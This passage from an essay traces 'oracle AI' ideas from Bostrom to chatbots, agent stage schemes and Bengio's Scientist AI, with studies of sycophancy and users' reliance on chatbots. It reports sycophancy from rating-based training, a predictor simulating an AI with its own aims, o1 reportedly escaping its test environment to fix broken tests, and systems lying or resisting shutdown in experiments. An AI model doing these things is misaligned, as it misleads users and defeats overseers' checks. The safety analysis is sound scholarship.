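Here π(*y*) is the probability that the chatbot writes this reply, π₀(*y*) is the probability that it would have done so before this step, and β is a number the developers choose. The second term keeps the chatbot's behaviour close to what it was before this step. Without it, the chatbot could start producing strange text that the reward model scores too highly. A reply is checked against the facts only if the person ranking it decides to do so.

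ChatGPT's users saw something very much like Armstrong's text-only oracle. They typed a question into an empty box and got a fluent reply on almost any subject, after which nothing happened until they typed again. This likeness came from the product's design. GitHub's Copilot, which had used a related network since 2021, looked nothing like an oracle because it completed programmers' lines of code.

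### Readers of Bostrom meet ChatGPT

Writers on AI safety had begun to connect language models with the oracle debate some months before ChatGPT. LessWrong's list of posts on oracle AI has two from 2021 and nine from 2022, six of them published before ChatGPT's release. One of these, from July 2022, discusses training goals for large language models. Editors can add old posts to such a list, so the dates don't show when anyone first classed language models with oracles.

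In January 2023 *Random thoughts on ChatGPT* compared the chatbot with the rest of Bostrom's precautions. Bostrom had considered letting an oracle answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", so that persuading someone would take much longer, but ChatGPT writes long passages of free text. He had suggested resetting the oracle after each answer to stop it from planning ahead, but ChatGPT uses the earlier messages in a conversation. He had also advised against motivating an oracle with rewards from humans, since this would give it a reason to manipulate them. The blogger's example was social media software, which is rewarded for keeping users engaged. ChatGPT would have been a better example, because OpenAI had trained it on human ratings.

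The blogger explicitly denied that ChatGPT was an oracle or had any agency. But in an online discussion soon after the chatbot's release, someone asked whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the whole range of human intellectual abilities, would now probably be "oracular". The questioner saw no current system that could develop into the standard danger described in AI safety writing, a machine that turns the world into paper clips because somebody gave it that goal.

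One participant replied by asking how anyone would stop a user from requesting a program that maximises his company's stock price and then running it. This was the old worry about the farmer and his harvesting robot. Another participant expected a sufficiently advanced oracle to turn itself into an agent and seek power. The questioner answered that a system must already want something before it can want to become an agent, and compared the issue to whether Gandhi would take a pill that made him a psychopath. That is a good objection to the idea that a predictor would spontaneously become an agent, but it doesn't address the risk of a user running the stock-price program.

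The reply that proved most accurate was that people still had strong incentives to build AI that makes plans and affects the world. A model that has learned how the world works is also an excellent starting point for training an agent, and companies began training agents from such models within months.

In a separate exchange, someone suggested that language models had turned out both more human-like and more oracle-like than people had imagined. Another participant answered that they were far too human-like to be oracles. Nothing in them resembled looking up facts in a database and applying transparent logic, he or she argued, and humans need decades of training to imitate an oracle and still do it badly. The person who had raised the subject replied that he meant "oracle" in Bostrom's sense, which concerns what a system can do rather than how it works inside. He expected language models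 to stop fitting even that definition, and mentioned Toolformer, a language model trained to call other programs such as a calculator.

People with no interest in superintelligence also compared chatbots to oracles. In *"The age of Socratic AI"?*, the linguistics blog Language Log quotes a man who considers the chatbot an "imperfect oracle" that people have to humour and question in very specific ways. The blog compares users who rank chatbots on leaderboards to Croesus, the Lydian king who tested several Greek oracles before deciding which to trust.

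### Does a chatbot only answer, and does it aim at the truth?

Descriptions of oracles tend to include four conditions: the machine only answers questions, it tries to answer truthfully, it has no goals, and its answers have no effect beyond informing the reader. Few writers demanded all four, and neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky ruled out an oracle with goals. But each condition matters, because different arguments for the safety of oracles rely on different conditions.

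When ChatGPT was released in November 2022, it could only produce text, so it did almost nothing but answer. According to Arbital, people often assume that an oracle is "boxed", or confined, and some treat the study of oracles as the study of boxed oracles. ChatGPT wasn't confined, since its users could paste its output anywhere, including into a computer that would run it as code.

Many of them were not asking questions either. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed how people take personal matters to chatbots, drawing in part on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models from February 2023 to May 2024. Writing and editing were the most common personal requests in that collection. Someone who asks for an email to a professor and sends it unread is, in a small way, using the chatbot as a genie, a system that carries out commands. The condition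 no longer held once companies connected chatbots to tools that act.

A language model learns to predict what people are likely to write, whether or not it is true. If 70 per cent of texts that open in a certain way go on to repeat a mistake, a perfect predictor will repeat it 70 per cent of the time. The network may still have the right information. According to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), such models often appear to learn representations of the outside world, and human performance is not an upper limit on theirs. But the paper also warned that there were no reliable techniques for steering their behaviour. Developers therefore could not simply instruct a model to report what its best information implied.

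Training on ratings can make this better or worse. Raters who know a subject will mark down errors. But suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and 60 per cent of raters prefer a reply that praises it to one that points out the flaw. By the formula above, the reward model will score the praise about 0.4 points higher, because log(0.6/0.4) is about 0.41. Reinforcement learning then makes praise more likely. This tendency to agree with users and tell them what they would like to hear is usually called sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

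Developers reward a chatbot for replies that somebody has read and liked. This is close to the reverse of the counterfactual oracle, which could earn a reward only for answers that nobody had read. Where developers can check results automatically, as in mathematics and programming, they use the better standard of correctness, and Cheng and colleagues note that developers increasingly concentrate on such fields. Chatbots are therefore trained to give true answers mainly where those answers are easy to verify, which excludes advice about a marriage or a career.

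### Goals, and language models as simulators

Whether a language model has goals depends partly on which part of the system one means. Janus, a LessWrong writer, took up this question in *Simulators*, published on 2 September 2022. Janus argued that "oracle", "agent" and "tool" were all poor descriptions of GPT, since each describes only one way of using the model. The post is nonetheless the highest-scoring on LessWrong's list about oracle AI, with 684 points.

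Janus proposed that a model trained only to predict text is a simulator, similar to the laws of physics, which govern everything that happens without favouring any of it. The characters that appear in the text are simulacra, the things being simulated. The model produces a physicist when given the opening of an interview with one, and a con man when given the opening of a con man's letter. The con man has aims and tells lies, but the model that generates his words would generate an honest man's just as readily.

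In probabilities, the reply is a mixture over the characters *c* who might be speaking:

P(reply | prompt) = Σ P(*c* | prompt) × P(reply | *c*, prompt).

Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of answering as an expert, who is right 95 per cent of the time, and a 20 per cent chance of answering as a crank, who is right 20 per cent of the time. Its reply is then right 80 per cent of the time. If the user adds that a specialist is answering, and this raises the chance of an expert answer to 95 per cent, the reply is right 91 per cent of the time, although the network has learned nothing new. This account explains why GPT-3's answers depended so much on the wording of the prompt better than the oracle picture does.

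The simulator view also makes a model's lack of goals less reassuring. A participant in the discussion about oracular AGI remarked that GPT could already produce agents, though not very capable ones. Even without goals of its own, a predictor could write the words of a character with very bad goals, and those words could do harm if someone connected them to a machine that carries them out. However, the simulator view describes what a model writes better than how it works. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* points out that experts could not yet interpret the inner workings of such models. Nobody could therefore confirm that a large network was only simulating.

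Evan Hubinger and colleagues, including the Rubi and Johannes who had written about underspecified oracles, developed the idea into a plan in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They assumed that a model is a predictor and asked how to get useful work from it safely. Conditioning a model means telling it something about the world the text is supposed to come from. For example, researchers could ask for a paper on AI safety from a world where people had worked on the problem for many more years. The method is related to the winning entries in Armstrong's contest, which had an oracle report what humans would have achieved by themselves.

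They saw a danger in asking for work that is too good. Imagine that the model expects one paper in a thousand to come from an AI. A human has a one in 100,000 chance of writing a brilliant solution, and an AI has a one in 100 chance. If the prompt describes a brilliant solution, the two explanations are about equally likely:

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, and 0.999 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00001.

The model would therefore be predicting what an AI would write half the time, and that AI might have its own aims. In 2019, cousin_it had found a similar flaw in counterfactual oracles. Researchers can lower the risk by asking for work only modestly better than what humans already produce, and by describing a world in which a human author is more likely.

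Two developments have made the plan harder to use. Chatbots now write a good deal of published text, so a model has more reason to assign a high probability to an AI author. If the starting share in the example were one half instead of one in a thousand, the model would attribute the brilliant solution to an AI 99.9 per cent of the time. Developers also rely much more on reinforcement learning, after which a reply is no longer just a prediction of what somebody would write. Hubinger and colleagues had left open whether training on ratings only selects a condition, as a prompt does, or turns the predictor into something else.

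The simulator view therefore fits a model best before its developers have trained it on ratings. A finished chatbot plays mostly one character, a helpful assistant, which its developers have rewarded for getting results. This does not necessarily give the chatbot one goal that it pursues everywhere. A commenter in one later discussion suggested that reinforcement learning teaches a model to steer particular situations in particular directions, and that where this training fails to generalize, the result may be noise or odd but harmless behaviour. But it is no longer safe to argue that a chatbot only predicts text and so cannot have goals.

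### What the answers do to people

An oracle's forecast can cause the event it predicts, as in the case of the bank, but most effects of chatbots on their users are less dramatic, and researchers have only recently begun to measure them. Cheng and colleagues use "oracle" for the role users give a language model when they treat it as an authority on personal questions. They sorted requests by what the user was trying to do and by whether the user left the judgement to the model or kept it. The last column of the table gives the share of each type in which users left the judgement to the model, in WildChat and in ThoughtTrace, a smaller collection of conversations from 2026.

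| What the user wants | Treats the AI as an oracle | Keeps the judgement | Share treating it as an oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| To understand someone | Asks whether a text message means that she is upset | Asks for several ways to read the message | Over 90% in both |
| To judge something | Asks whether the boss was unfair | Asks what would make criticism fair | Over 90% in both |
| To choose an action | Asks for a decision | Asks for a range of options | 44% and 45% |
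| To write something | Asks for a finished message | Asks for edits to a draft | 56% and 52% |

The researchers checked a language model against two human experts, then used it to sort the prompts. In WildChat, 11,087 of the 60,376 prompts that passed a first filter for personal content (about 18 per cent) fell into one of these types. In ThoughtTrace, 3,227 of 8,526 did (about 38 per cent). Purely factual questions, fiction and tasks for agents did not count.

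Fifty-two people also donated their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. Among their personal requests, the share that treated the AI as an oracle rose steadily. As a share of all messages, oracle use rose from 7.3 to 13.0 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the earliest figure comes from 82 messages by three people. Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named the role they gave the AI most often. After seeing the analysis, 23 said they used AI more than they would like.

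To find out why people do this, the researchers asked 520 other people to discuss a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to accept a job offer. Some knew they were talking to an AI. The rest believed they were talking to another participant, but their partner was a language model playing a human. People treated the AI as an oracle in 20.0 per cent of their messages and the supposed human in 11.1 per cent. But in their first messages the rates were 29.7 and 26.4 per cent, a gap that chance could easily explain. Because the clear difference appeared only after the first message, it may come from how the two partners replied rather than from what people believe about AI.

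Participants who sent at least one such message changed their minds by an average of 1.16 points on the study's scale, compared with 0.89 for those who sent none. The first group may already have been more open to persuasion when they arrived. Whether the conversation partner was presented as an AI or as a human made no difference to how much people changed their minds.

The best evidence that the style of an answer affects what people do next comes from a three-week experiment that randomly assigned 1,015 participants to a chatbot that flattered them, one that contradicted them, or one that did neither. Cheng and colleagues later analysed the 95,405 messages and found that people treated the chatbot as an oracle in 5.4 per cent of messages to the flattering one and 5.5 per cent to the contradicting one, against 4.4 per cent to the one that did neither. With the flattering chatbot, the share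 also grew over the three weeks, mostly because people increasingly asked it to interpret themselves and others. The effect is small, about one message in a hundred, but random assignment makes it hard to attribute to differences between the people in each group. Rubi and Johannes had worried about an oracle that shapes its answers to get easier questions later. In this experiment, the answers changed later questions even though nobody had trained the chatbots to do that.

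### Which models give oracular responses

Cheng and colleagues also classified the models' responses. They defined a response as oracular if it supplies an interpretation, a decision or a script and so takes judgement away from the user. If someone asks whether to do a PhD, advice to do one is oracular, even with good evidence. Giving facts about PhD programmes or asking questions that help the person reflect is not oracular.

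This study's definition is nearly the opposite of how the superintelligence debate used the word. For Bostrom, a machine that reported only facts and left every decision to humans would be an ideal example of an oracle, but its responses would not be oracular under this definition. The definition is closer to Muehlhauser's "advisor", and to doctors' complaint in 1990 about programs that deliver verdicts.

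In the responses users originally received, GPT-4 was more oracular than the older GPT-3.5 in WildChat, and xAI's Grok had the highest rate of oracular responses in ThoughtTrace. But these models had answered different prompts, so the researchers also gave the same prompts to several newer models, of which GPT-5.5 was the most oracular. On the ThoughtTrace prompts, small models that anyone can download were generally less oracular than large proprietary ones.

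That last comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of training, because every downloadable model in it was small, with seven to nine billion parameters. A further test may help explain the result. The researchers told each model to decide, before replying, whether the user wanted a fast answer, lasting understanding or help in working the matter out alone. The three large company models chose the fast answer 49 to 58 per cent of the time, and the small ones at most 8 per cent. Models gave less oracular responses when the researchers told them that the user wanted to work things out alone. The small models also became less oracular after extra training on pairs of responses in which the less oracular one counted as better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the preferred responses for that training and was also the main judge of the results, though the researchers checked its judgements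 against those of humans and other models.

A chatbot that leaves the judgement to its user may be less popular. The researchers showed 198 people pairs of responses, one from an original model and one from its less oracular version. People who simply chose the response they would prefer took the less oracular one 46 per cent of the time, while those who chose as if they wanted to reason about the situation themselves took it 53 per cent of the time. Both margins are narrow, but developers who train on the first kind of choice will push their models slightly towards oracular responses with every round. Only six of the 52 people who had donated their chat histories preferred an AI that answers personal questions by telling them what to do. Another 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusions, and 24 wanted an equal balance.

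## 2023–2026: Stage schemes put chatbots first and agents next

In the year after ChatGPT's release, researchers began sorting AI systems into numbered levels, as car engineers already did with self-driving cars. Companies, economists and business speakers later made their own lists. Most put chatbots at or near the bottom and agents higher up, which resembles the old forecast that oracles would come before machines that act. But the lists rank different things, some of which have no natural order in time.

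### Ability and autonomy

One of the earliest schemes, "Levels of AGI", came from Google DeepMind in November 2023. It grades a system by how well it performs and on how wide a range of tasks (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, *Position*). Shane Legg, a co-author, had defended passive predictors against Yudkowsky in 2008.

At Level 1, "Emerging", a system does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. From Level 2 upwards, it is compared with adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one, at Level 5, outperforms everybody. A general system's overall level is the one it reaches on most mental tasks. In September 2023 the researchers judged ChatGPT Competent at short essays and simple programming but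 only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they placed it at Level 1.

These grades don't depend on whether a machine acts, so one that only answered questions could reach the top grade by answering better than any human. Morris and colleagues list "oracular abilities", meaning very good predictions from large amounts of data, among the skills humans lack that a machine might have at the last stage, superintelligence.

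"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy separately from capability, on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 0 people work without AI. At Level 1 they use it as a tool for small jobs, such as checking grammar. At Level 2 AI is a "consultant" that does a substantial part of the work, but only when a person calls on it, as when a language model summarises documents. ChatGPT in 2023 was mostly at this level. At Level 3 AI is a "collaborator" that shares the work equally, at Level 4 it is an "expert" that leads while a person gives feedback, and at Level 5 it is a fully autonomous "agent".

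The researchers thought that greater ability would "unlock" higher levels on the autonomy scale, but that designers could still choose lower ones. They compared this to a driving instructor who might still want an ordinary car after fully self-driving ones become common. They expected full autonomy to work well only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence, and described autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked".

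*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates the two even further. It shows how a developer could run the same agent at any of five levels of autonomy without changing its model, tools, surroundings or the user's request. The levels depend on the user's role. At Level 2 the user is a collaborator, and at Level 3 the user is a consultant to an agent that takes the initiative in planning, whereas in the DeepMind scheme the consultant is the machine. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, presents both scales alongside a third that grades agents by their performance on tasks.

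If a developer can change a system's level without changing the model, the order in which products appear depends partly on what companies choose to sell.

### Chatbots, reasoners, agents

OpenAI's list is more clearly a sequence. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* reported that in July 2024 the company showed its staff five levels on the way to AGI. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the company's wording. "Chatbots" converse in ordinary language, "Reasoners" solve problems as well as humans, "Agents" take actions, "Innovators" help with invention, and "Organizations" do the work of an organisation.

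Executives told staff that OpenAI was at Level 1 and close to Level 2. According to Bloomberg, a reasoner would solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate but no tools, and an agent could spend several days acting for a user. OpenAI called the list a work in progress and planned to show it to investors, so it also served as a statement of what the company intended to build.

The five levels describe different achievements, so a system could reach a high level without passing through the lower ones. Morris and colleagues rate DeepMind's AlphaFold above the world's top scientists at predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of building blocks. It arguably aids invention, as OpenAI's Level 4 requires, but it cannot hold a conversation or act on anyone's behalf. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level* raises the further problem that the list is supposed to concern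 human-level AI but its upper levels describe superintelligence, since no single human can do the work of a whole organisation.

Economists later put dates on a similar sequence to compare it with changes in employment. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) divides AI into four stages, starting with machine learning and then chatbots. For each later stage, it gives the month when a leading company first made such a system widely available and the month when people began to use its abilities widely at work.

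| Stage | First widely available | Widely used at work |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | November 2022 | March 2023 |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | January 2025 |
| AI agents | May 2025 | January 2026 |

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, often at length, before answering. It can still be an oracle, because those steps may lead only to a short text for someone to read.

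### Oracle, genie, agent

Some schemes use Bostrom's terms. Aichemist Vaults' *The Oracle, The Genie, The Agent* summarises an April 2026 talk by Lior Weinstein on how people use AI. In this scheme, a user asks an oracle a question, such as what the capital of France is, and gives a genie a command, such as writing an email to explain a delay. An agent gets a goal, such as five promising sales calls this week, and works out the steps for itself.

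Weinstein's levels describe requests, so the same chatbot can be used at more than one level. A user who asks ChatGPT for the capital of France is at the first level, and moves to the second by asking it to write an email. Aichemist Vaults' *The Three Levels of AI Interaction*, another summary of the talk, accordingly defines the scheme as a maturity model for AI use. The summaries disagree about which level most users have reached. One places most current users at the genie level, though it also reports that the event's main argument was that most people are stuck at the oracle level. The other says most users never leave the oracle level.

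Bostrom would not have considered the email writer much of a genie, because a person still has to send the message. Weinstein also replaces the sovereign with an agent that pursues one goal for its user, which is closer to Bostrom's genie. People in business kept Bostrom's names but applied each one to a weaker system.

Superagentic AI's *SuperOptiX Agent Tiers* uses the sequence to sell software. The company's five tiers are Oracle, Genie, Protocol, Superagent and Sovereign. It credits Bostrom's book and Sam Altman's stages of AGI as inspiration. Oracle and Genie are free, and customers pay for the rest.

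Nobody can be credited with a scheme that calls its first phase "oracular". Weinstein and Superagentic AI use the noun "Oracle". *Just don't make a utility maximizer*, the online discussion about whether the first AGI would be oracular, uses the adjective but doesn't set out a series of phases. The expression may have come from several people using an ordinary word to describe the first phase of a familiar sequence.

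The schemes compare as follows.

| Scheme | Orders systems by | Place of chatbots | Place of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, ability | Performance across many tasks | Level 1 of 5 in 2023 | No separate level |
| Morris and colleagues, autonomy | Division of work between human and AI | Mostly Level 2 of 5 | Level 5 |
| OpenAI | A series of different abilities | Level 1 of 5 | Level 3 |
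| Dominski and colleagues | Dated advances in technology | Stage 2 of 4 | Stage 4 |
| Weinstein | What the user asks for | Level 1 or 2 of 3 | Level 3 |

Definitions of "agent" vary more than definitions of "chatbot". OpenAI's agent works for several days, while DeepMind's must be fully autonomous, behave well without constant oversight and know when to consult a human. In Fortune's *Agentic AI moves beyond hype* (2025), a Level 1 agent only has to recommend what to do next, such as how to settle a customer's complaint, which makes it a tool by Karnofsky's definition.

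### What people hoped to gain from the order

People who cared about safety used the forecast that question-answerers come first to choose what to work on. If the first very capable AI is likely to be a question-answerer, researchers should work out how to make question-answerers safe before they turn to harder designs. They can also test their ideas on chatbots instead of arguing about machines that nobody has built.

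Question-answering systems also seem to pose a smaller safety problem. One participant in a forum debate argued that dropping agency removes much of the problem, including the need to choose the machine's goals and the danger that it hides its real aims during training. The participant thought the main remaining difficulty was rewarding truth instead of flattery. Morris and colleagues similarly list over-trust, radicalisation and targeted manipulation as risks of a consultant, and leave misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with what people want, until the agent at Level 5. Their list is a judgement about where each risk first becomes important, and it does not show that a consultant's aims are always harmless.

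The other use was to have question-answerers help with whatever came next, as Bostrom had suggested in 2005. The participant in the forum debate said that building an oracle and asking it how to avoid the danger from other people's agents was an excellent plan. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested starting with non-agentic AI as a path to safe agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists AI safety among the fields in which his proposed system could help researchers.

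The same participant complained that critics of oracles often say a safe question-answerer is hard to build, then, when challenged, switch to saying that somebody else will build an agent anyway. The first problem requires better methods of training and testing the machine. But if rivals are the problem, the oracle's owners need time, because even a perfectly safe oracle may arrive too late or do too little.

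How much time they get depends on where one starts counting. According to the dates Dominski and colleagues give, the first widely available agent came 30 months after the first widely available chatbot. But early chatbots were poor at research. If only reasoning models are good enough to help much with safety work, the gap shrinks to eight months, from September 2024 to May 2025. That is hardly enough time for a research group to plan a project, run it and persuade companies to adopt the results.

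The eight months may make the problem look worse than it is, because question-answerers remained available after agents arrived. Safety researchers can keep consulting them while agents are too weak to cause a catastrophe. The relevant period runs from the first question-answerer that is useful for safety work to the first agent that is really dangerous, and product release dates don't identify either one.

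A participant in *Just don't make a utility maximizer* doubted that people could use such a period well, because even a human-like AI thinks much faster than humans and would have an advantage when events moved too fast for people to follow or direct. Researchers would receive advice faster than they could check it.

*LLMs as a planning overhang* goes further and suggests that putting question-answerers first could make agents more dangerous. A language model that is good at planning is fairly harmless by itself, but someone could later build an agent that uses it as a ready-made planner. If planning ability improves for five years before people add the ability to act, the first agents will start with five years' progress in planning, and society will have had no practice with weaker ones. The post therefore considers the reverse policy of speeding up agents and slowing down planners, so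 that influential agents arrive while they are still fairly weak.

That policy would bring on sooner the danger it is meant to reduce, and it would work only if people learned enough from weak agents to control strong ones. But the argument exposes a gap in the case for building oracles first, because anyone who wants to build an agent can use the same progress in question-answering.

### Why tools tend to become agents

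The argument that the first stage would be short predates ChatGPT. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016 and since revised, Gwern argued that people would come to prefer machines that act, because acting makes a machine more useful and better at learning. The "Want" in the title is figurative, since the pressure to build agents comes mostly from users and developers.

The economic half of the argument resembles Kaj's point of 2008 about slow humans, but adds Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a whole process gains when one part of it becomes faster. Suppose a human check takes up a share *h* of the time a job needs, and AI makes the rest *s* times as fast. The whole job then becomes

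1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times as fast. If the check takes half the original time, an AI that is 10 times as fast makes the job only 1.8 times as fast. Even if it is 1,000 times as fast, the job is not quite twice as fast, because the human still needs as long as before. In the first case, dropping the check would make the remaining process 11 times faster, and in the second about 1,000 times. Better AI therefore makes the human more expensive to keep. Gwern expects people eventually to accept an AI that is worse in other ways in order to save this time.

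The human may also stop improving the result. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later the players mainly chose among the programs' suggestions. From about 2007, wins increasingly came from human errors that the other side's program could exploit, including mouse slips. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings. Humans are unusually easy to remove from chess because the rules are fixed and everybody agrees who has won. A person checking a hospital's treatment plan, by contrast, may have information about the patient that the machine lacks.

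Gwern also points out that advice is usually a substitute for what people want. An investor who asks which shares to buy wants the profit, and would often prefer a program that made it for him. Law, fear of rare disasters and special circumstances may slow the shift from tools to agents, but Gwern expects the pressure for it to persist. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might recommend the shift itself. If someone asks a tool for the best plan within his resources, those resources include the tool, and the most effective plan may be to let it act.

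The other half of Gwern's argument is about intelligence, and holds that a system that can choose its data learns faster than one that takes whatever it receives. Suppose a drug works above some unknown dose between 0 and 1, and researchers want to find that dose to within a thousandth. If they test doses at random, they need on the order of a thousand tests. If they choose each dose after seeing the previous result, they can test the midpoint, then the middle of the half that must contain the threshold, and so on. Ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern cites a general result of this kind for a toy problem, where the data needed for an error of ε falls from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε).

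AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is his best example. It first learned to predict human players' moves, as a tool might. It then played against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman strength and led it to positions absent from the human games.

But AlphaGo could learn this way without touching anything outside a computer. Gwern's examples of action range from robots and web searches to a network choosing which part of a picture to examine more closely. An oracle could make many of these choices while confined to a computer. The examples show that good question-answerers are likely to contain a lot of search and decision-making, which supports Yudkowsky's 2008 view, but not that they need to be able to act in the world. The argument for letting a machine do so is strongest when the necessary information doesn't exist yet, for example when somebody has to run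 an experiment.

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to only communicate, so it has every option a tool has, plus others it can ignore when they are useless. Gwern adds the conditions that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

The proof also assumes that the agent chooses by the right standard. Suppose a tool can give two answers, worth 5 and 6 to the user, and gives the better one. An agent has the same two answers and a third option worth −100 to the user, which it picks because its faulty scoring rule rates that option at 10. More options are sure to help the user only if the machine shares the user's aims. The safety debate is about how to give machines the right aims, so the proof assumes that the main problem is already solved. Gwern's economic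 argument still holds, because a company may adopt an agent before it discovers what is wrong with the scoring rule.

Others replied that an agent's intelligence would still come mostly from prediction. On this view, very large models gain a great deal of general ability from training on fixed collections of text, and learning by trial and error adds comparatively little for the same amount of computing. Turning a predictor into an agent would then require adding fairly little. Gwern partly agrees, describing trial and error as a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

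### How the sequence turned out

Language models support much of this reply. GPT-3 acquired its broad abilities by predicting text, without needing to act first. Reasoning models then improved through trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which fits Gwern's account of learning. But many of those problems were math or programming exercises that a model could attempt without any power over the outside world.

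Turning such a model into an agent takes something close to the "master" program that Tallinn described in 2011. A program gives the model a goal and a list of commands it may use, such as searching the web or running code. The model writes a command, and the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This loop repeats until the model writes that it has finished. A coding agent uses it to edit software, run tests, read the error messages and try again.

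Because the loop is so simple, people tried it early. Within weeks of OpenAI giving outside programmers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, somebody had connected it to a command line, through which a user controls a computer, and tried to make it work by itself. This was more than two years before ChatGPT, so attempts to build agents from language models are older than the chatbot stage that supposedly came before them. An agent good enough for a leading company to sell widely came later.

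The middle stages of OpenAI's sequence also overlapped. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. OpenAI had released o1 as a reasoning model, which would put it at Level 2, yet here it was acting on computers. The website's account also matches Gwern's prediction about motives. It says that laboratories are trying to make AI agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

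Dominski and colleagues give some idea of how much each stage added. They took 19,281 work tasks from nearly 900 occupations, divided them into 99,157 smaller ones, and had three language models rate what AI could do with each piece at every stage. Their exposure score is

*E* = ⅓ × [*A* + *B* + (100 − *C*)].

*A* is the percentage of the task's time that AI could save, *B* is the percentage of the task that AI could complete without a person, and *C* is the percentage on which people keep an advantage, for example because somebody has to be physically present. If AI could save 60 per cent of the time and complete 40 per cent of the task alone, and people kept an advantage on 30 per cent, the score would be (60 + 40 + (100 − 30))/3, or about 57.

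The average score across occupations rises from about 12 before chatbots to 27 with chatbots, 36 with reasoning models and 45 with agents. *B*, the share that AI could complete alone, rises most at the agent stage, as expected if agents are better at finishing jobs. But the score for computer programmers rises by 64.7 points over the whole period, and 53.3 of those points come before agents, so agents do not look like a sudden break even in programming. Office support work gains relatively more from agents, which account for 19.1 of its 58.5 points.

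These scores are estimates of what AI could do, and the raters based them on the economists' descriptions of the four stages, so they are not independent evidence that the stages came in that order. The three raters' scores differed most for agents. OpenAI's model gave the highest scores for the stage before chatbots and the lowest for agents, while Anthropic's did the opposite.

Evidence from actual use is weaker. In surveys from August 2025 to May 2026, the share of workers in an occupation who used generative AI correlated at 0.57 with the occupation's exposure to reasoning models, and equally with its exposure to agents. Exposure to agents therefore predicted AI use no better than exposure to reasoning models did. Dominski and colleagues date the widespread use of agents at work only from January 2026, eight months after their release, whereas chatbots and reasoning models each took four.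 Agents may take longer because an employer has to give them access to files and accounts and decide who is responsible for their mistakes.

Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, cite the consulting firm KPMG for a much faster spread, from 11 per cent of organisations in the first quarter of 2025 to 42 per cent in the third. Such figures depend heavily on what a company counts as an agent. On the scale in Fortune, software that suggests a reply to a customer counts as an agent, while agents that work together across organisations were still "largely aspirational" in September 2025.

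Language-model chatbots, reasoners and agents therefore became widely available in that order, as OpenAI had predicted. This is a weak test of a forecast about technology, because OpenAI helped decide which products were released and its forecast may have been self-fulfilling. DeepMind's guess about autonomy is harder to judge. Companies sold agents long before anyone agreed that Exceptional AGI had arrived, but they could call a product an agent without meeting DeepMind's demanding definition.

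The order of chatbots before agents does not hold for AI in general. AlphaGo chose moves to win at Go years before ChatGPT was released. Gwern also mentions that YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that learns from the results of its recommendations. Chatbots came first only among systems that can handle almost any subject in ordinary language, the kind most of the schemes were meant to describe.

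Most of the schemes also leave out what a system is permitted to do. If one company lets a model read a calendar and another lets the same model make payments, OpenAI's list would put both systems at Level 3, although a mistake by the second could empty an account. The autonomy scales come closer to covering this, since they measure how much a person still decides, but a user can stop deciding without changing any setting by approving every suggestion unread.

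## 2025–2026: Proposals to build systems that only answer

ChatGPT only answered questions when it came out, because OpenAI had not yet connected it to anything else. By 2025 the leading companies were building agents, so developers who wanted a system that only answered had to choose to leave out the ability to act. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported that OpenAI and Google were investing heavily in agents and hoped to create virtual employees who could do practically any human job.

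Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award and helped to develop the neural networks behind these products, argued for leaving agency out. He told TIME that people did not need agents to benefit from AI. In his view, a cure for cancer would not be worth having if another version of the same AI went rogue and killed billions of people. Recent cases of AI systems that lied, cheated or tried to avoid shutdown also worried him. Almost all of these cases came from contrived experiments, some of which told the system to pursue its goal whatever the consequences, so they are better evidence of what agents can do than of how often they will do it.

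### Scientist AI

In February 2025 Bengio and twelve colleagues described an alternative called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They acknowledged that it resembles the oracles of Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. Scientist AI is even closer to the passive predictor that Legg defended in 2008.

The first of its two parts, a world model, generates theories that could explain the available data. Each theory is a set of statements about causes and effects, in ordinary or formal language. The world model does not pick a winner but gives every theory a weight:

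P(theory | data) ∝ 2^(−*L*) × P(data | theory).

*L* is the theory's length in bits, so the first factor favours simple theories and the second favours theories that fit the data. A theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with a weight 1,024 times smaller, so it must fit the data 1,024 times better to reach the same weight.

The second part, an inference machine, takes a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, and averages what the theories predict:

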